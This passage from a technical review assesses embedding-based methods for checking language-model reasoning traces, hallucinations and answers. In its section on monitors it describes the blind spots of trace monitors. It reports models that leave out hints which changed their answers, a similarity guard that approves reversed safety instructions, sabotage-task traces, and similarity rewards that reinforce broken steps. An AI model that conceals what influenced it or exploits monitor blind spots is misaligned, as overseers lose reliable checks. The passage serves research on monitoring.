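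The best embedding scores reached 0.97 to 1.00 on four datasets and 0.89 and 0.94 on the other two. But these figures cover only the kind of edit that ROSCOE detected best in each dataset. The appendix gives separate results for each kind, and the table shows those for MATH, a set of competition problems, using the best of six embedding scores for each edit.

| Planted edit | all-mpnet-base-v2 | SimCSE | SimCSE trained on planted edits |
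|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated step | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Step from another problem | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Removed step | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Negated step | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| One number replaced | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| Numbers shuffled | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Operations shuffled | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

A repeated step is easy to find because the embeddings of the two copies have a cosine similarity of 1. But repeating a step, such as "5 × 12 = 60", leaves the trace sound. The edits that do break a trace were hard to detect with either ordinary encoder.

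The last column has the most encouraging result for embeddings. Golovneva and colleagues trained SimCSE contrastively, with the problem as the query, the original solution as the positive and an edited solution as a hard negative. Encoders rarely see such near-copies in training, and training on them made a large difference here. The big gains came from Info-Chain, which uses a single vector for the whole trace. It reached 0.85 for replaced numbers, while the best score that compares individual steps reached 0.73. Training can therefore overcome some of the dilution, but this result isn't evidence for comparing steps.

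The trained encoder was also tested on the same 12 rules it was trained on. It may have learned to recognise text edited by a program, much as the contradiction detectors learned to recognise GPT-4's style.

The contradiction model, which reads two sentences together, sometimes worked well without any of this training. On EntailmentBank, a set of science explanations, it detected negated steps with an AUROC of 0.93, while the untrained encoders scored at best 0.61 with all-mpnet-base-v2 and 0.76 with SimCSE. It was much weaker on MATH, at 0.61 for negated steps and 0.67 for shuffled numbers, so it isn't a general solution for mathematics either.

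### Why a reference made the test too easy

ROSCOE can also compare a trace with a reference, and many scores then reached an AUROC of exactly 1.00. The reference was the original solution, and half of the test traces were identical to it, so their vectors had a cosine of 1 with its vector. The other half were edited copies, and almost any edit lowers the cosine. A threshold just below 1 therefore separates the two groups perfectly.

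Golovneva and colleagues explain this. ROUGE, which counts shared words and word sequences, also scored 1.00 on all six datasets. A program that checks whether two files are identical would do just as well. Sound solutions in different words are what make reasoning difficult to check, and the test contains none. If it included them, the threshold near 1 would reject them along with the broken copies.

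### Real errors and human judges

The researchers then had five experts label errors in about 1,000 traces written by language models, mostly GPT-3. These labels are a much closer measure of soundness, because in each step the experts marked faulty logic, arithmetic errors and contradictions with the problem. But they also marked grammar mistakes, redundancy and repetition, which a sound trace can contain.

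The embedding scores matched the experts' judgments much less closely than they matched the planted edits. On four of the five datasets, the highest embedding score was for redundancy. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the best AUROC was 0.82 for redundancy but only 0.60 for faulty logic, which the experts found in 57 of 200 solutions. Info-Chain with the trained encoder, which had done so well on planted edits, scored 0.55 for faulty logic and 0.56 for arithmetic errors, neither distinguishable from chance. Only seven solutions had an arithmetic error, so the 0.56 is very uncertain.

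One repetition score, with the untrained SimCSE, reached 0.78 for arithmetic errors. Repeating a step doesn't cause miscalculations, so trace length is a more plausible explanation. The score depends on the most similar pair of steps, and a trace with k steps has k(k − 1)/2 pairs. Longer traces therefore tend to look more repetitive, and they also have more steps where a mistake can occur.

The planted edits show how strongly length can affect this score. On EQASC, a set of short explanations, every trace with a step removed scored better than every intact one. Many of these explanations probably had only two steps, so removing one left no pair of steps to compare.

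Choosing a threshold is also a problem. Info-Chain separated traces with repeated steps from intact ones in both EntailmentBank and EQASC, but at different levels. A threshold of about 0.95, chosen on EntailmentBank, would flag almost every EQASC trace, including the intact ones. Golovneva and colleagues found similar shifts across their scores and the older measures they used for comparison. Someone using ROSCOE on a new kind of problem would need labelled examples of that kind to set the threshold.

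### Graphs of similar sentences

ROSCOE looks at steps one or two at a time. *Sparse Spectral Signatures of Reasoning* (Balaji, 2026) instead turns the whole trace into a graph. The method has four stages:

1. Split the trace into sentences and embed each one.
2. Make each sentence a node, and draw an edge between two nodes if their cosine exceeds a cutoff.
3. Write the graph as a matrix called the Laplacian.
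4. Calculate statistics from the Laplacian's eigenvalues, which together form its spectrum.

Let A be a matrix with a 1 for every pair of connected sentences and a 0 for every other pair, and let D be a diagonal matrix with each sentence's number of edges. The Laplacian is L = D − A. If we assign a number $x_i$ to each sentence, then

$$x^\top L x = \sum_{\text{edges } (i,j)} (x_i - x_j)^2 .$$

The sum is small when connected sentences have similar numbers. The eigenvalues of L reflect how well connected the graph is, because they describe how easily the numbers can vary across the graph without differing much along edges. The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of separate pieces in the graph.

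If a trace has four sentences, each similar only to its neighbours, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.59, 2 and 3.41. If the second and third sentences are on different subjects, the middle edge disappears, the graph splits into two pairs, and the eigenvalues become 0, 0, 2 and 2. A jump between subjects therefore changes the spectrum, which could help find a step unrelated to the problem.

A wrong sign would usually go unnoticed. Changing "60 − 18 = 42" to "18 − 60 = 42" shifts a few cosines slightly, but the graph stays the same unless one of them crosses the cutoff. The eigenvalues also don't depend on the order of the sentences, so reversing a proof leaves its spectrum unchanged, even though the reversed version may use every result before deriving it.

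Balaji tested the method on 2,400 traces from four language models, including Claude Sonnet 4, in mathematics, first-order logic and deductive reasoning. The spectral statistics distinguished correct from incorrect reasoning significantly in nine of the 12 combinations of model and subject. The highest AUROC was 0.77.

Even a weak result can be statistically significant here. The combinations average 200 traces each, and with 100 correct and 100 incorrect traces, an AUROC of about 0.58 is significant. The 0.77 is the best of the 12 results, so a typical one is lower.

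If "correct" means a right final answer, some traces labelled correct will contain invalid steps, as the physics and grade-school studies showed. The spectrum could then predict whether an answer is right without separating sound from broken reasoning. Difficulty might explain such a result, because harder problems lead to more wrong answers and probably to longer traces that try several approaches, which would change the graph.

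The spectral statistics improved on simpler measures of the text by up to 14.9%, so the graphs seem to contain some extra information. But the largest gains came where the simpler measures were weakest. A stricter test would compare traces of similar length for the same problem, with labels for the first false step like those Yeadon and colleagues collected.

### Edges that mean more than similarity

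An edge in these graphs only means that two sentences are similar. Soundness depends on whether one follows from the other, and cosine similarity can't represent that direction. Two other methods also use graphs but don't derive the edges from cosine similarity.

*LCoT-GV* (2026) describes a verifier that splits a long trace into steps at words such as "So" and "Wait", then represents the steps as nodes in a graph, using their embeddings as node features. To create the edges, a separate model classifies whether one step in a pair entails or contradicts the other. A graph neural network, which updates each node using its neighbours, then predicts whether each step is correct. The labels apply to individual steps, so they suit the task of finding a broken one. However, any success would be partly due to the entailment model, because it makes a comparison that cosine similarity between embeddings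 can't.

*Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) leaves text embeddings out of its main predictor. The predictor receives the position of each step and the links between steps, but not the wording of the steps. Each link records how one step relates to another, for example by inference, observation or repetition, and how strong the dependency is. This design can be used to study whether the structure of a trace helps predict its quality. Such a predictor would miss a wrong number that left all the links unchanged.

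### Components and loops

Topological methods use a range of distance cutoffs instead of a single one. They start with each step's vector as a separate point, then gradually raise the distance within which two points count as connected. As this distance grows, groups of points merge, and loops appear and later fill in. This technique, called persistent homology, records the distances at which each group or loop appears and disappears.

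Four points at the corners of a square with sides of length 1 are separate components below a distance of 1. At 1, the sides connect and form a loop. At 1.41, the diagonals also connect and the loop fills in, having lasted for a distance of 0.41. In a trace, such a loop would mean that the steps move through several subjects and return near the start without passing through the middle.

*Understanding Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models via Topological Data Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) interprets loops as redundancy or circular reasoning. It compares prompting a model to reason in a single chain of steps, a tree with alternative branches, and a graph whose branches can join. These are its results on GSM8K.

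| Prompting method | Correct answers | Average number of loops |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 67.0% | 0.08 |
| Tree | 75.5% | 0.27 |
| Graph | 79.0% | 0.70 |

More loops were associated with more correct answers, and the order was the same on two other datasets. In successful attempts, the path to the final answer tended to be simpler, with fewer loops. The researchers conclude that exploring broadly helps and that the successful line of argument is then more direct.

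But the comparison can't show that loops indicate good or bad reasoning. The labels are final answers, and the table compares averages for three prompting methods. Trees and graphs explore more possibilities, which could separately raise accuracy and create loops. The final path could also be simpler because it is only part of the exploration and so has fewer points.

Each vector combines a step's embedding with a code for its position, and the kind of code differs between prompting methods. Some of the difference in shape may therefore come from the codes rather than the content of the steps.

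Tan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Reasoning*, looked at individual traces. They had eight models solve 180 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and embedded every step with all-mpnet-base-v2. They then aligned each trace with a solution from an online mathematics community, using an algorithm from biology for comparing sequences. The algorithm matches similar steps in the same order and can skip steps on either side. They measured quality by the average cosine similarity of the matched steps.

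The researchers tried to predict this alignment score from the topology of the trace. On average, 28 topological features explained 23.6% of the score's variation within a model's traces, compared with 6.4% for a handful of simpler graph features. But with so many features and only 180 traces per model, even random numbers would explain about 14%. After the usual correction for this, the figures were 11.2% and 3.2%. Across all 1,440 traces analyzed together, the topological features explained about 7% after correction.

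The label, the alignment score, is itself a cosine, so even a much better prediction of it wouldn't show that topology detects errors. A trace that copies the reference but changes one sign would score almost perfectly, while a sound solution by another method could score badly. Tan and colleagues call the alignment score a measure of quality, but caution that changing the encoder, the distance measure or the way steps are split can create or remove loops without changing the logic.

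### Topology without embeddings

*Reasoning is topologically simple* (Kapulkin and Kershaw, November 2026) avoids that problem by not using embeddings. Its test tracks which words occur together in a sentence. Suppose the first sentence connects "packs" with "pens", the second connects "pens" with "friends", and the third connects "friends" with "packs". The three words then form a loop. If the seventh sentence uses all three, it fills the loop, which has lasted for four sentences.

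Kapulkin and Kershaw suspected that good reasoning combines its ideas and so closes such loops quickly. They added up the lifetimes of all loops in a text and divided the total by the average total for randomly shuffled versions of the same text. A score below 1 means the text is simpler than its shuffled versions. They then compared four kinds of text.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Types of prose, 24 texts each | Median of 0.54 for mathematics, 0.67 for philosophy, 0.73 for history and 0.87 for short stories |
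| Human and AI mathematics papers, 135 pairs | Human paper simpler in 126 pairs |
| Reasoning traces of 48 models on AIME problems | Rank correlation of −0.44 between a model's score and its general capability |
| Traces with and without a secret sabotage task, 26 settings | Simpler without sabotage in 19 settings |

The differences are clear, but none of the comparisons used traces labeled as sound or broken. Philosophy differs from short stories in much more than its reasoning. The AI papers came from OpenAI's release of solutions to hundreds of open problems, so their higher scores may reflect how hard they are to read, which is weak evidence about whether the proofs hold. An agent with a secret second task also has more to write about, which could leave more loops open even if each step is valid.

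Kapulkin and Kershaw controlled for length by cutting the texts to the same number of sentences. In the comparison of models, they used the first 100 sentences of each trace and discarded shorter traces. This rules out total length as a simple explanation, but it leaves out the later steps of longer traces, where a model often reaches its conclusion. For models that usually write short traces, the remaining traces may have come from harder problems.

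They describe the relation between reasoning and simplicity as a statistical tendency that can't show whether an individual text is correct. The method can miss small errors because it treats each sentence as a set of words, so "60 minus 18" and "18 minus 60" are the same.

### Signals from inside the generating model

A language model also produces vectors, called hidden states, while it writes. These can reflect information missing from the text, such as how close the model came to choosing another word. Methods that use hidden states are sometimes grouped with the ones above because they use the same mathematics, but their results are not direct evidence about text embeddings, since a text encoder receives only the finished text.

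Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalars*, treat the hidden states of the final layer as a path with one point per token. They first use examples of correct and incorrect reasoning to find eight directions in which the two kinds of path differ most. Within those directions they measure two things. Progress is the distance between the start and end of the path, divided by the number of tokens:

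$$M = \frac{\lVert z_T - z_0 \rVert}{T}.$$

The other measure is curvature, which is high when the path turns sharply. Correct reasoning tended to make more progress with less curvature. Incorrect reasoning often alternated between exploring and reconsidering, a pattern the researchers call a hesitation loop.

On six benchmarks, the geometric method reached AUROCs from 0.72 to 0.87 with a version of DeepSeek-R1. Three of the six exceed 0.77, the best result for similarity graphs, though those were tested on different models and problems. Much of the geometric method's success seems to come from the hidden states themselves, since a simple probe trained on them scored from 0.71 to 0.84 and came within 0.01 of the method on GSM8K and MATH.

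If two traces cover the same distance, one with twice as many tokens gets half the progress score. Hard problems may well lead to both longer traces and more wrong answers, so low progress could partly be a sign of difficulty. Hesitation is also an unreliable sign of broken reasoning, because a model can reconsider several times and reach a valid proof, or make a wrong inference without hesitating.

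Other methods use the model's attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others. *Geometry of Reason* (2026) builds a graph with tokens as nodes and attention weights as edges, then calculates the spectrum of its Laplacian. It tests whether valid mathematical reasoning has a characteristic spectrum, and its label is closer to soundness than a final answer is. Balaji's sentence graphs adapt the graph method for models whose attention weights aren't public. Their edges represent similarity between sentences instead of the movement of information between tokens, so good results with one kind of graph don't carry over to the other.

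*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) examines the model's internal computation in more detail. For each step, it traces how features in the network influence one another and turns the resulting graph into a list of numbers. A classifier then uses these numbers to predict whether the step is correct. The method evaluates individual steps, as a check on soundness should, but it requires access to the computation that produced them, so it can't be used with only the text of a trace. The same limitation applies to any method that reads hidden states or attention.

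## Embedding-based monitors

A monitor with only the text of a trace has to compare the text's embedding with something else, and the main options are a source, the model's other answers and a listed concept.

| Design | When the alarm goes off | A fault it can register | A fault it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from a source or an approved text | The text is far from the source | A solution to the pens problem drifts into a different problem | "18 − 60 = 42" |
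| Agreement among sampled answers | Repeated answers are far apart | The model guesses and gets a different number each time | Every sample misreads 18 as 16 |
| Closeness to a listed concept | A sentence is near the concept | A plan to delete logs, in words that no keyword list contains | Any fault that nobody listed |

### Distance from a source

Many AI systems search a collection of documents and write an answer from what they find. Researchers call the answer a hallucination if the documents don't support it. According to the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), embedding-based detectors assume that the embedding of a faithful answer lies close to those of its sources.

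Sinha tested this assumption in *The Semantic Illusion* (December 2025). The detector's score averages three parts: the distance between the answer and the nearest document, an entailment model's estimate of how poorly the documents support the answer's weakest sentence, and the share of words in the answer with no similar word in the documents. A higher score means a hallucination is more likely.

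Sinha set the threshold by conformal prediction, which uses examples to control how often a detector misses. It takes four steps:

1. Collect answers that contain hallucinations and score each one.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Decide what share of hallucinations the detector may miss, such as 5%.
4. Set the threshold so that this share of the scores lies below it, and flag every new answer that reaches it.

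Suppose the threshold is the lowest score among 19 example hallucinations. A new hallucination from the same source is as likely as any of them to score lowest of the 20, so the chance of missing it is 1 in 20, however good or bad the encoder is. But this guarantee doesn't limit how many faithful answers are wrongly flagged, because the calibration uses only hallucinations.

The table shows the results when Sinha aimed to flag 95% of hallucinations.

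| Benchmark | Origin of the hallucinations | Hallucinations flagged | Faithful answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | Six models, including GPT-4 | 94.5% | 88% |
| WikiBio | GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50% |

On Natural Questions, hallucinations scored 0.49 on average and faithful answers 0.11, so a threshold of 0.474 separated them. On HaluEval, the averages were 0.33 and 0.30, and both groups were widely spread. Some HaluEval hallucinations were very close to the source, so flagging 95% of all the hallucinations required a threshold of 0.060, which also flagged every faithful answer in the test.

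Allowing more misses barely reduced false alarms. When the detector flagged about 80% of HaluEval's hallucinations, it still flagged 90% of the faithful answers. Flagging 80% of all answers at random would have caught about as many hallucinations with fewer false alarms.

Replacing the encoder with a larger one from OpenAI left the false-positive rate at 100%. A cross-encoder built for search flagged 99% of faithful answers and a combination of entailment models flagged 57%, so the problem isn't limited to embeddings. GPT-4o-mini, which read the document and the answer together, flagged only 7%. It caught only 67% of the hallucinations, but when the embedding-based detector caught about the same share, it flagged roughly 78% of faithful answers.

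### Which false answers move the vector

The last three benchmarks, which Sinha calls real, differ in how natural their errors are. Researchers asked ChatGPT to write HaluEval's false answers, while RAGTruth contains errors that models made during ordinary tasks. The 88% for RAGTruth is therefore better evidence about deployed systems, although it comes from only 65 faithful answers. The 50% for WikiBio is even less certain, because only about 19 of the 238 biographies are free of hallucinations.

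Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, got a very different result on HaluEval. The cosine similarity between each answer and its question separated correct from false answers with an AUROC of 0.941, so Sinha's conclusion that embeddings can't access the relevant information is too strong for this benchmark. But Marín doesn't consider this a success, and suspects that the score mostly reflects traces of the instruction to write something false.

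To avoid such traces, Marín had a person without expert knowledge answer 212 questions from memory and matched the lengths of the false and correct answers. The correct answer was closer to the question in 69% to 78% of pairs, depending on the encoder, compared with 88% to 97% on HaluEval. Guessing would give 50%. One person wrote all the false answers, so the rates could differ for other writers.

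The kind of mistake mattered more than the choice of encoder. In fields where mistakes tend to bring in vocabulary from another subject, such as explaining the gene-editing tool CRISPR by describing the repair of misfolded proteins, the correct answer was closer 87.8% of the time. The rate was 56.9% in fields with mistakes that keep the sentence pattern of a correct answer and change only what it claims, such as a false description of what a database command does.

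On TruthfulQA, a collection of common misconceptions, the AUROC fell to 0.365, so the false answers tended to be closer to the question than the true ones. An entailment model did worse, at 0.311. A classifier trained on the embeddings reached 0.731, but Marín attributes this to style, since the true answers are longer and more hedged. A wrong sign in a trace changes neither the vocabulary nor the style, so it should be at least as hard to detect as these misconceptions.

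### A guard for approved instructions

A monitor can also compare a text with an approved version of it. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* includes an audit of one such monitor from a production system for AI agents. The monitor embeds an instruction and its rewritten version, and raises an alarm if their cosine similarity falls below 0.60. Frias tested it on the same two sets of altered instructions used in the repair tests described earlier.

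The guard accepted every edit in the test, both the 15 faithful rewrites and the 56 edits that changed the meaning. Those 56 all had a cosine of at least 0.832 with the original, far above the level below which the guard raises an alarm. One changed "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" to an instruction to administer the drug, and its cosine was 0.961.

A higher threshold wouldn't have fixed this. Even when Frias chose the threshold using the test data, balanced accuracy was at most 0.573 on the first set and 0.550 on the second. The next table shows how well the score ranked altered instructions as further from the original than faithful rewrites.

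| Edit | AUROC, first set | AUROC, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened obligation, such as "must" to "should" | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Changed quantity or unit | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Deleted constraint | 0.480 | 0.467 |

In the first set, every instruction with a weakened obligation was closer to the original than any faithful rewrite was. The two sets have only five and ten faithful rewrites, so the exact figures are uncertain. The wording imbalance that the matched pairs removed also lowers the AUROC here, but a deployed guard would face the same imbalance.

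Negation, the best-known weakness of embeddings, wasn't the worst case here. Truong and colleagues' method of retraining the encoder might even make the guard less sensitive to weakened obligations, because it moves hedged sentences closer to the originals.

### Grading answers by closeness to a reference

LlamaIndex, a toolkit for building applications with language models, includes a grader that accepts an answer if its cosine similarity to a reference answer is at least 0.8. On Frias's texts, the grader accepted 42.5% to 85% of wrong answers, depending on the encoder, and accepted right answers only 2.5 to 17.5 percentage points more often. The texts are short hypotheses and instructions, so the rates may differ for ordinary questions and answers.

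A much larger comparison found a similar problem with biographies. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) tested whether language models know particular people, with a language model judging about 128,000 responses. Responses that showed knowledge of the person had an average cosine similarity of 0.88 with the reference, compared with 0.80 for the others. An invented biography of a computer scientist can still describe the right field, and the two groups overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them.

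Embedding similarity to a reference answer is much better at identifying wrong answers when they use different words from the reference. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical questions, answers that a language-model judge accepted had an average cosine similarity of 0.695 with the reference, compared with 0.284 for those it rejected. But the accepted answers also contained 71% of the reference's words on average, compared with 21% for the rejected ones, so counting shared words would have shown much the same difference.

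Researchers sometimes use embedding similarity to create the labels for testing other detectors. *BEACON* (2026) labels an answer correct if its cosine similarity to a reference answer exceeds 0.85, but acknowledges that this can miss subtle factual errors. If a detector catches an error that the label missed, the catch is counted as a false alarm.

Similarity to the correct final answer isn't a reliable sign of sound reasoning either. *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (2025) used averaged token vectors from a language model to compare the text up to each step with the correct answer. The similarity generally rose as the reasoning went on, but with little difference between correct and incorrect traces.

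### Agreement among sampled answers

Without a reference answer, a monitor can compare several of the model's replies to the same question. The replies should agree if the model has learned the answer and will probably differ if it hasn't. Earlier methods compared them sentence by sentence or token by token. Besta, Paleari and colleagues (2024) argued in *CheckEmbed* that encoders had become good enough to compare whole replies using one vector each.

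Their method embeds about ten replies and calculates the cosine similarity between every pair. They suggest trusting the answer if the average is above about 0.9 and the standard deviation is below about 0.05. These limits are rough, since their own example of a confident answer has a standard deviation of 0.06.

The early results were encouraging. On WikiBio, where people had marked each sentence of GPT-3's biographies as accurate or inaccurate, the agreement between embeddings had a rank correlation of up to 0.76 with accuracy. A method based on an entailment model reached 0.74 but took more than 30 times as long, and GPT-4o as a judge reached only 0.39. The errors in this dataset suit the method, though. Sinha examined 30 of the biographies and found that 73% of the hallucinations were invented facts, such as awards, and a model that invents an award will often invent a different one next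 time.

To test small errors, Besta and colleagues also had a language model insert one to ten mistakes into summaries of legal articles. The scores were clearly lower only when a summary had more than five mistakes. With scientific descriptions, one mistake was enough, so the method's sensitivity depends heavily on the kind of text.

The best recent evidence for comparing samples by embedding comes from Sankalpana, Vipulanandan and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)*. They sampled ten short answers to each question and gave each pair of embeddings e_i and e_j a weight:

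$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert e_i-e_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The method then combines the weights into an entropy, which is low when the answers cluster together. The best value of σ was 0.1, which makes the method sensitive enough to tell answers apart even when all their cosines are high. At that value, a pair with a cosine of 0.99 gets a weight of 0.37, while a pair at 0.95 gets less than 0.01.

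Across five datasets and six language models, the entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.793. It beat an otherwise identical method that used an entailment model in all 24 combinations of dataset and language model that didn't involve arithmetic. On SVAMP, a set of elementary arithmetic word problems, the embeddings tied once and lost five times, with an average AUROC of 0.80 compared with 0.82. The difference is small, but it fits the evidence that encoders represent numbers poorly. The researchers chose σ on the same datasets they report, so the results may be slightly optimistic. The language models are also several years old.

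Retraining the encoder can help too. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) found that an ordinary encoder gave an average cosine of 0.91 to pairs containing a correct answer and a version with only the key fact changed. Entailment models had the opposite problem, scoring pairs of correct answers with very different lengths at only 0.29. The researchers trained an encoder to read the question with each answer and place correct answers close together and incorrect ones further away. The best method using this encoder reached an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the best existing method.

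This training assumes that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing. That is reasonable for "What is the capital of France?" but not for reasoning traces. If some samples of the pens problem multiply first and others count full packs, their embeddings may differ even though every trace is sound. Comparing only the final answers avoids this false alarm but leaves the steps unchecked.

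*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) splits a long reply into separate claims and checks each one against the other sampled replies. It uses an entailment model when comparing a claim with a whole reply, because cosine similarity is meant for texts of similar length. This simple comparison did at least as well as more complicated ways of scoring claims. The method could be adapted to reasoning steps, but a sound step that appears in only one sample would look suspicious.

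Comparing samples cannot catch a mistake that the model makes every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, collected wrong answers that a model repeated in all 15 extra samples. A detector based on agreement had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on these errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples. The detector used an entailment model, but perfect embeddings would have the same problem because the answers agree.

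Larger models made fewer errors that varied from one answer to the next, but no fewer consistent errors. A second model may help catch the consistent ones, because different models often make different mistakes. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B consistently gave the same wrong answer, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%.

### Closeness to a listed concept

Some monitors look for particular content. Developers write a short description, such as "deleting the activity logs", and the monitor compares the description's embedding with that of each sentence in a trace. If any sentence is close enough, the monitor flags the trace. This can catch "wipe the record of what we ran", which a search for "delete" and "logs" would miss.

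The monitor may also flag "I must not delete the activity logs", because the sentence is about the same topic. A trace from a log-management task could stay close to the concept throughout, whether or not it contains a plan to delete the logs. Developers would therefore need ordinary traces of the same task for comparison. They would also need to test several descriptions of the concept, since rewording the description changes every cosine similarity.

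Broken reasoning is a poor target for this design because it isn't a topic. The sentence "18 − 60 = 42" contains an arithmetic error without being about arithmetic errors, so there is no particular reason to expect its embedding to be close to that of the phrase "arithmetic error". A correct sentence about checking for mistakes may well be closer.

### What monitors can detect in a trace

Embeddings are much better suited to detecting a change of topic or approach. Sinha's detector had no false positives when the hallucinations were answers to other questions. In *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025), embeddings also did fairly well at distinguishing approaches to the same mathematics problem. A language model classified 77.2% of the pairs of solutions with high cosines as using the same approach, and 90.6% of the pairs with low cosines as using different approaches. The test left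 out pairs with intermediate cosines, which are probably harder to classify.

A monitor could use this to detect that an agent has left its assigned task or that a model has switched methods. Neither change makes a trace unsound, and a trace can contain a false step without either one, so the monitor would be more useful for choosing which traces to examine than for deciding whether they are sound.

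Most published monitors of reasoning traces are language models that read the text. They can compare a step with the premises, but they make mistakes. In *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) added misleading hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours a wrong answer. They then had a language model check the traces for signs that the hint had influenced the answer.

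The monitor missed few cases where a model switched to the suggested answer, but it raised many false alarms. For Qwen3-14B, the researchers reported a 54.7% rate of alarms despite an unchanged answer. They multiplied the overall alarm rate by the share of unchanged answers, so the figure is only an estimate of how often an alarm and an unchanged answer occurred together.

Models also often left out hints that had changed their answers, especially hints involving restricted information. Neither an encoder nor a language model can read a hint that isn't in the text, but a language model may detect that the stated reasons don't support the answer. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the monitor flagged a plausible-looking justification for the suggested answer even though the model hadn't disclosed using the hint.

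## Embedding similarity and diversity as rewards

A flaw in an embedding score can change the model when the score is used as a reward, but not when it is only used to monitor traces. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, so if the score slightly favours one kind of trace, the model will gradually write more of that kind, whether or not the developers wanted it.

In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts a problem several times, a program scores the attempts, and training raises the probability of those that scored well. The score can be computed from embeddings, either as a closeness reward, based on similarity to a reference, or as a diversity reward, based on distance from the model's other attempts.

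### Scoring attempts as a group

Most of the studies below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from 2024. For each problem it takes four steps:

1. The model writes several attempts, often six or eight.
2. A program gives each attempt a reward, for example 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.
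4. Training raises the probability of every token in attempts that come out positive and lowers it in attempts that come out negative, with a limit on how far one update can go.

The number from step 3 is the attempt's advantage. For attempt i with reward $r_i$ it is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where μ is the group's average and σ its standard deviation. If two of four attempts are right, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right attempts get +1 and the wrong ones −1. If all four are right, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem.

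All the tokens in an attempt share the same advantage, so if a trace with a false step reaches the right answer, training reinforces the false step too. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences in reward, which matters once the reward includes a similarity score.

### Paying for closeness

The simplest closeness reward needs no answer checker. In December 2025, Plashchinsky (2025), in *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)*, had a large "parent" model answer each prompt once, then rewarded a small "child" model for giving answers with similar embeddings. If $e_p$ and $e_c$ are the two embeddings, the reward is

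$$R = \max(0, \cos(e_p, e_c))^{\alpha},$$

where an exponent α above 1 makes the reward fall faster as similarity drops. The children were versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They trained on five short tasks, such as giving an antonym or turning a positive sentence into a negative one. The training method was PPO, an older relative of GRPO that estimates the expected reward with a second network instead of a group average.

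The average reward rose on all five tasks, reaching about 0.7 to 0.8 for antonyms. When only exactly correct answers earned a reward, the average stayed near zero, because GPT-2 hardly ever produced one and so had almost nothing to learn from. The main advantage of a similarity score is that it gives partial credit. But these reward curves show average similarity, and an average of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of the answers were right. The antonym result is especially doubtful because encoders often give a word and its opposite similar embeddings.

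Plashchinsky acknowledges that the child can't systematically outperform the parent and will copy its errors, that generic or templated answers can score well without doing the task, and that the reward has all the encoder's blind spots.

In May 2026, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, used a closeness reward to teach a model Tibetan. Their formula ignores any similarity s up to a threshold τ and rescales the rest:

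$$R_{\text{sim}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s \le \tau \\ \dfrac{s-\tau}{1-\tau} & \text{if } s > \tau. \end{cases}$$

They set τ to roughly the level the model had reached after brief initial training. The full reward is 1.5 times this score, plus 1 if the output doesn't mix languages.

For translation between Tibetan and Chinese, GRPO with this reward raised the average similarity to the reference from 0.56 to 0.72. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data reached 0.83, and a language-model judge preferred its translations 59% to 34%. But the fine-tuned model scored lower on Chinese reading comprehension, 41.8 compared with 47.0. For Tibetan headlines, the judge preferred the GRPO model, 51% to 35%. The researchers caution that some overfitting is unavoidable because Tibetan data is scarce and narrow.

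A closeness reward seems reasonable for headlines, because many wordings are acceptable and small differences rarely matter. Neither study rewarded reasoning traces, in which small differences do matter.

Suppose two attempts at the pens problem both end in 42. One is a sound paraphrase of the reference, and the other is a near-copy with a broken step. The reward is 1 for the right answer plus 0.2 times the similarity to the reference. The similarities are illustrative.

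| | Sound paraphrase | Broken near-copy |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the reference | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Reward | 1.172 | 1.194 |
| Difference from the average of 1.183 | −0.011 | +0.011 |
| Advantage | −1 | +1 |

The rewards differ by less than 2%, but training now discourages the sound trace as strongly as it would discourage a wrong answer in an evenly split group. Lowering the weight from 0.2 to 0.02 doesn't help, because the gap between the rewards and their standard deviation both shrink tenfold, leaving the advantages at −1 and +1. In a group of eight attempts with the right answer, made up of one broken near-copy and seven sound paraphrases at 0.86, the broken one gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38 each.

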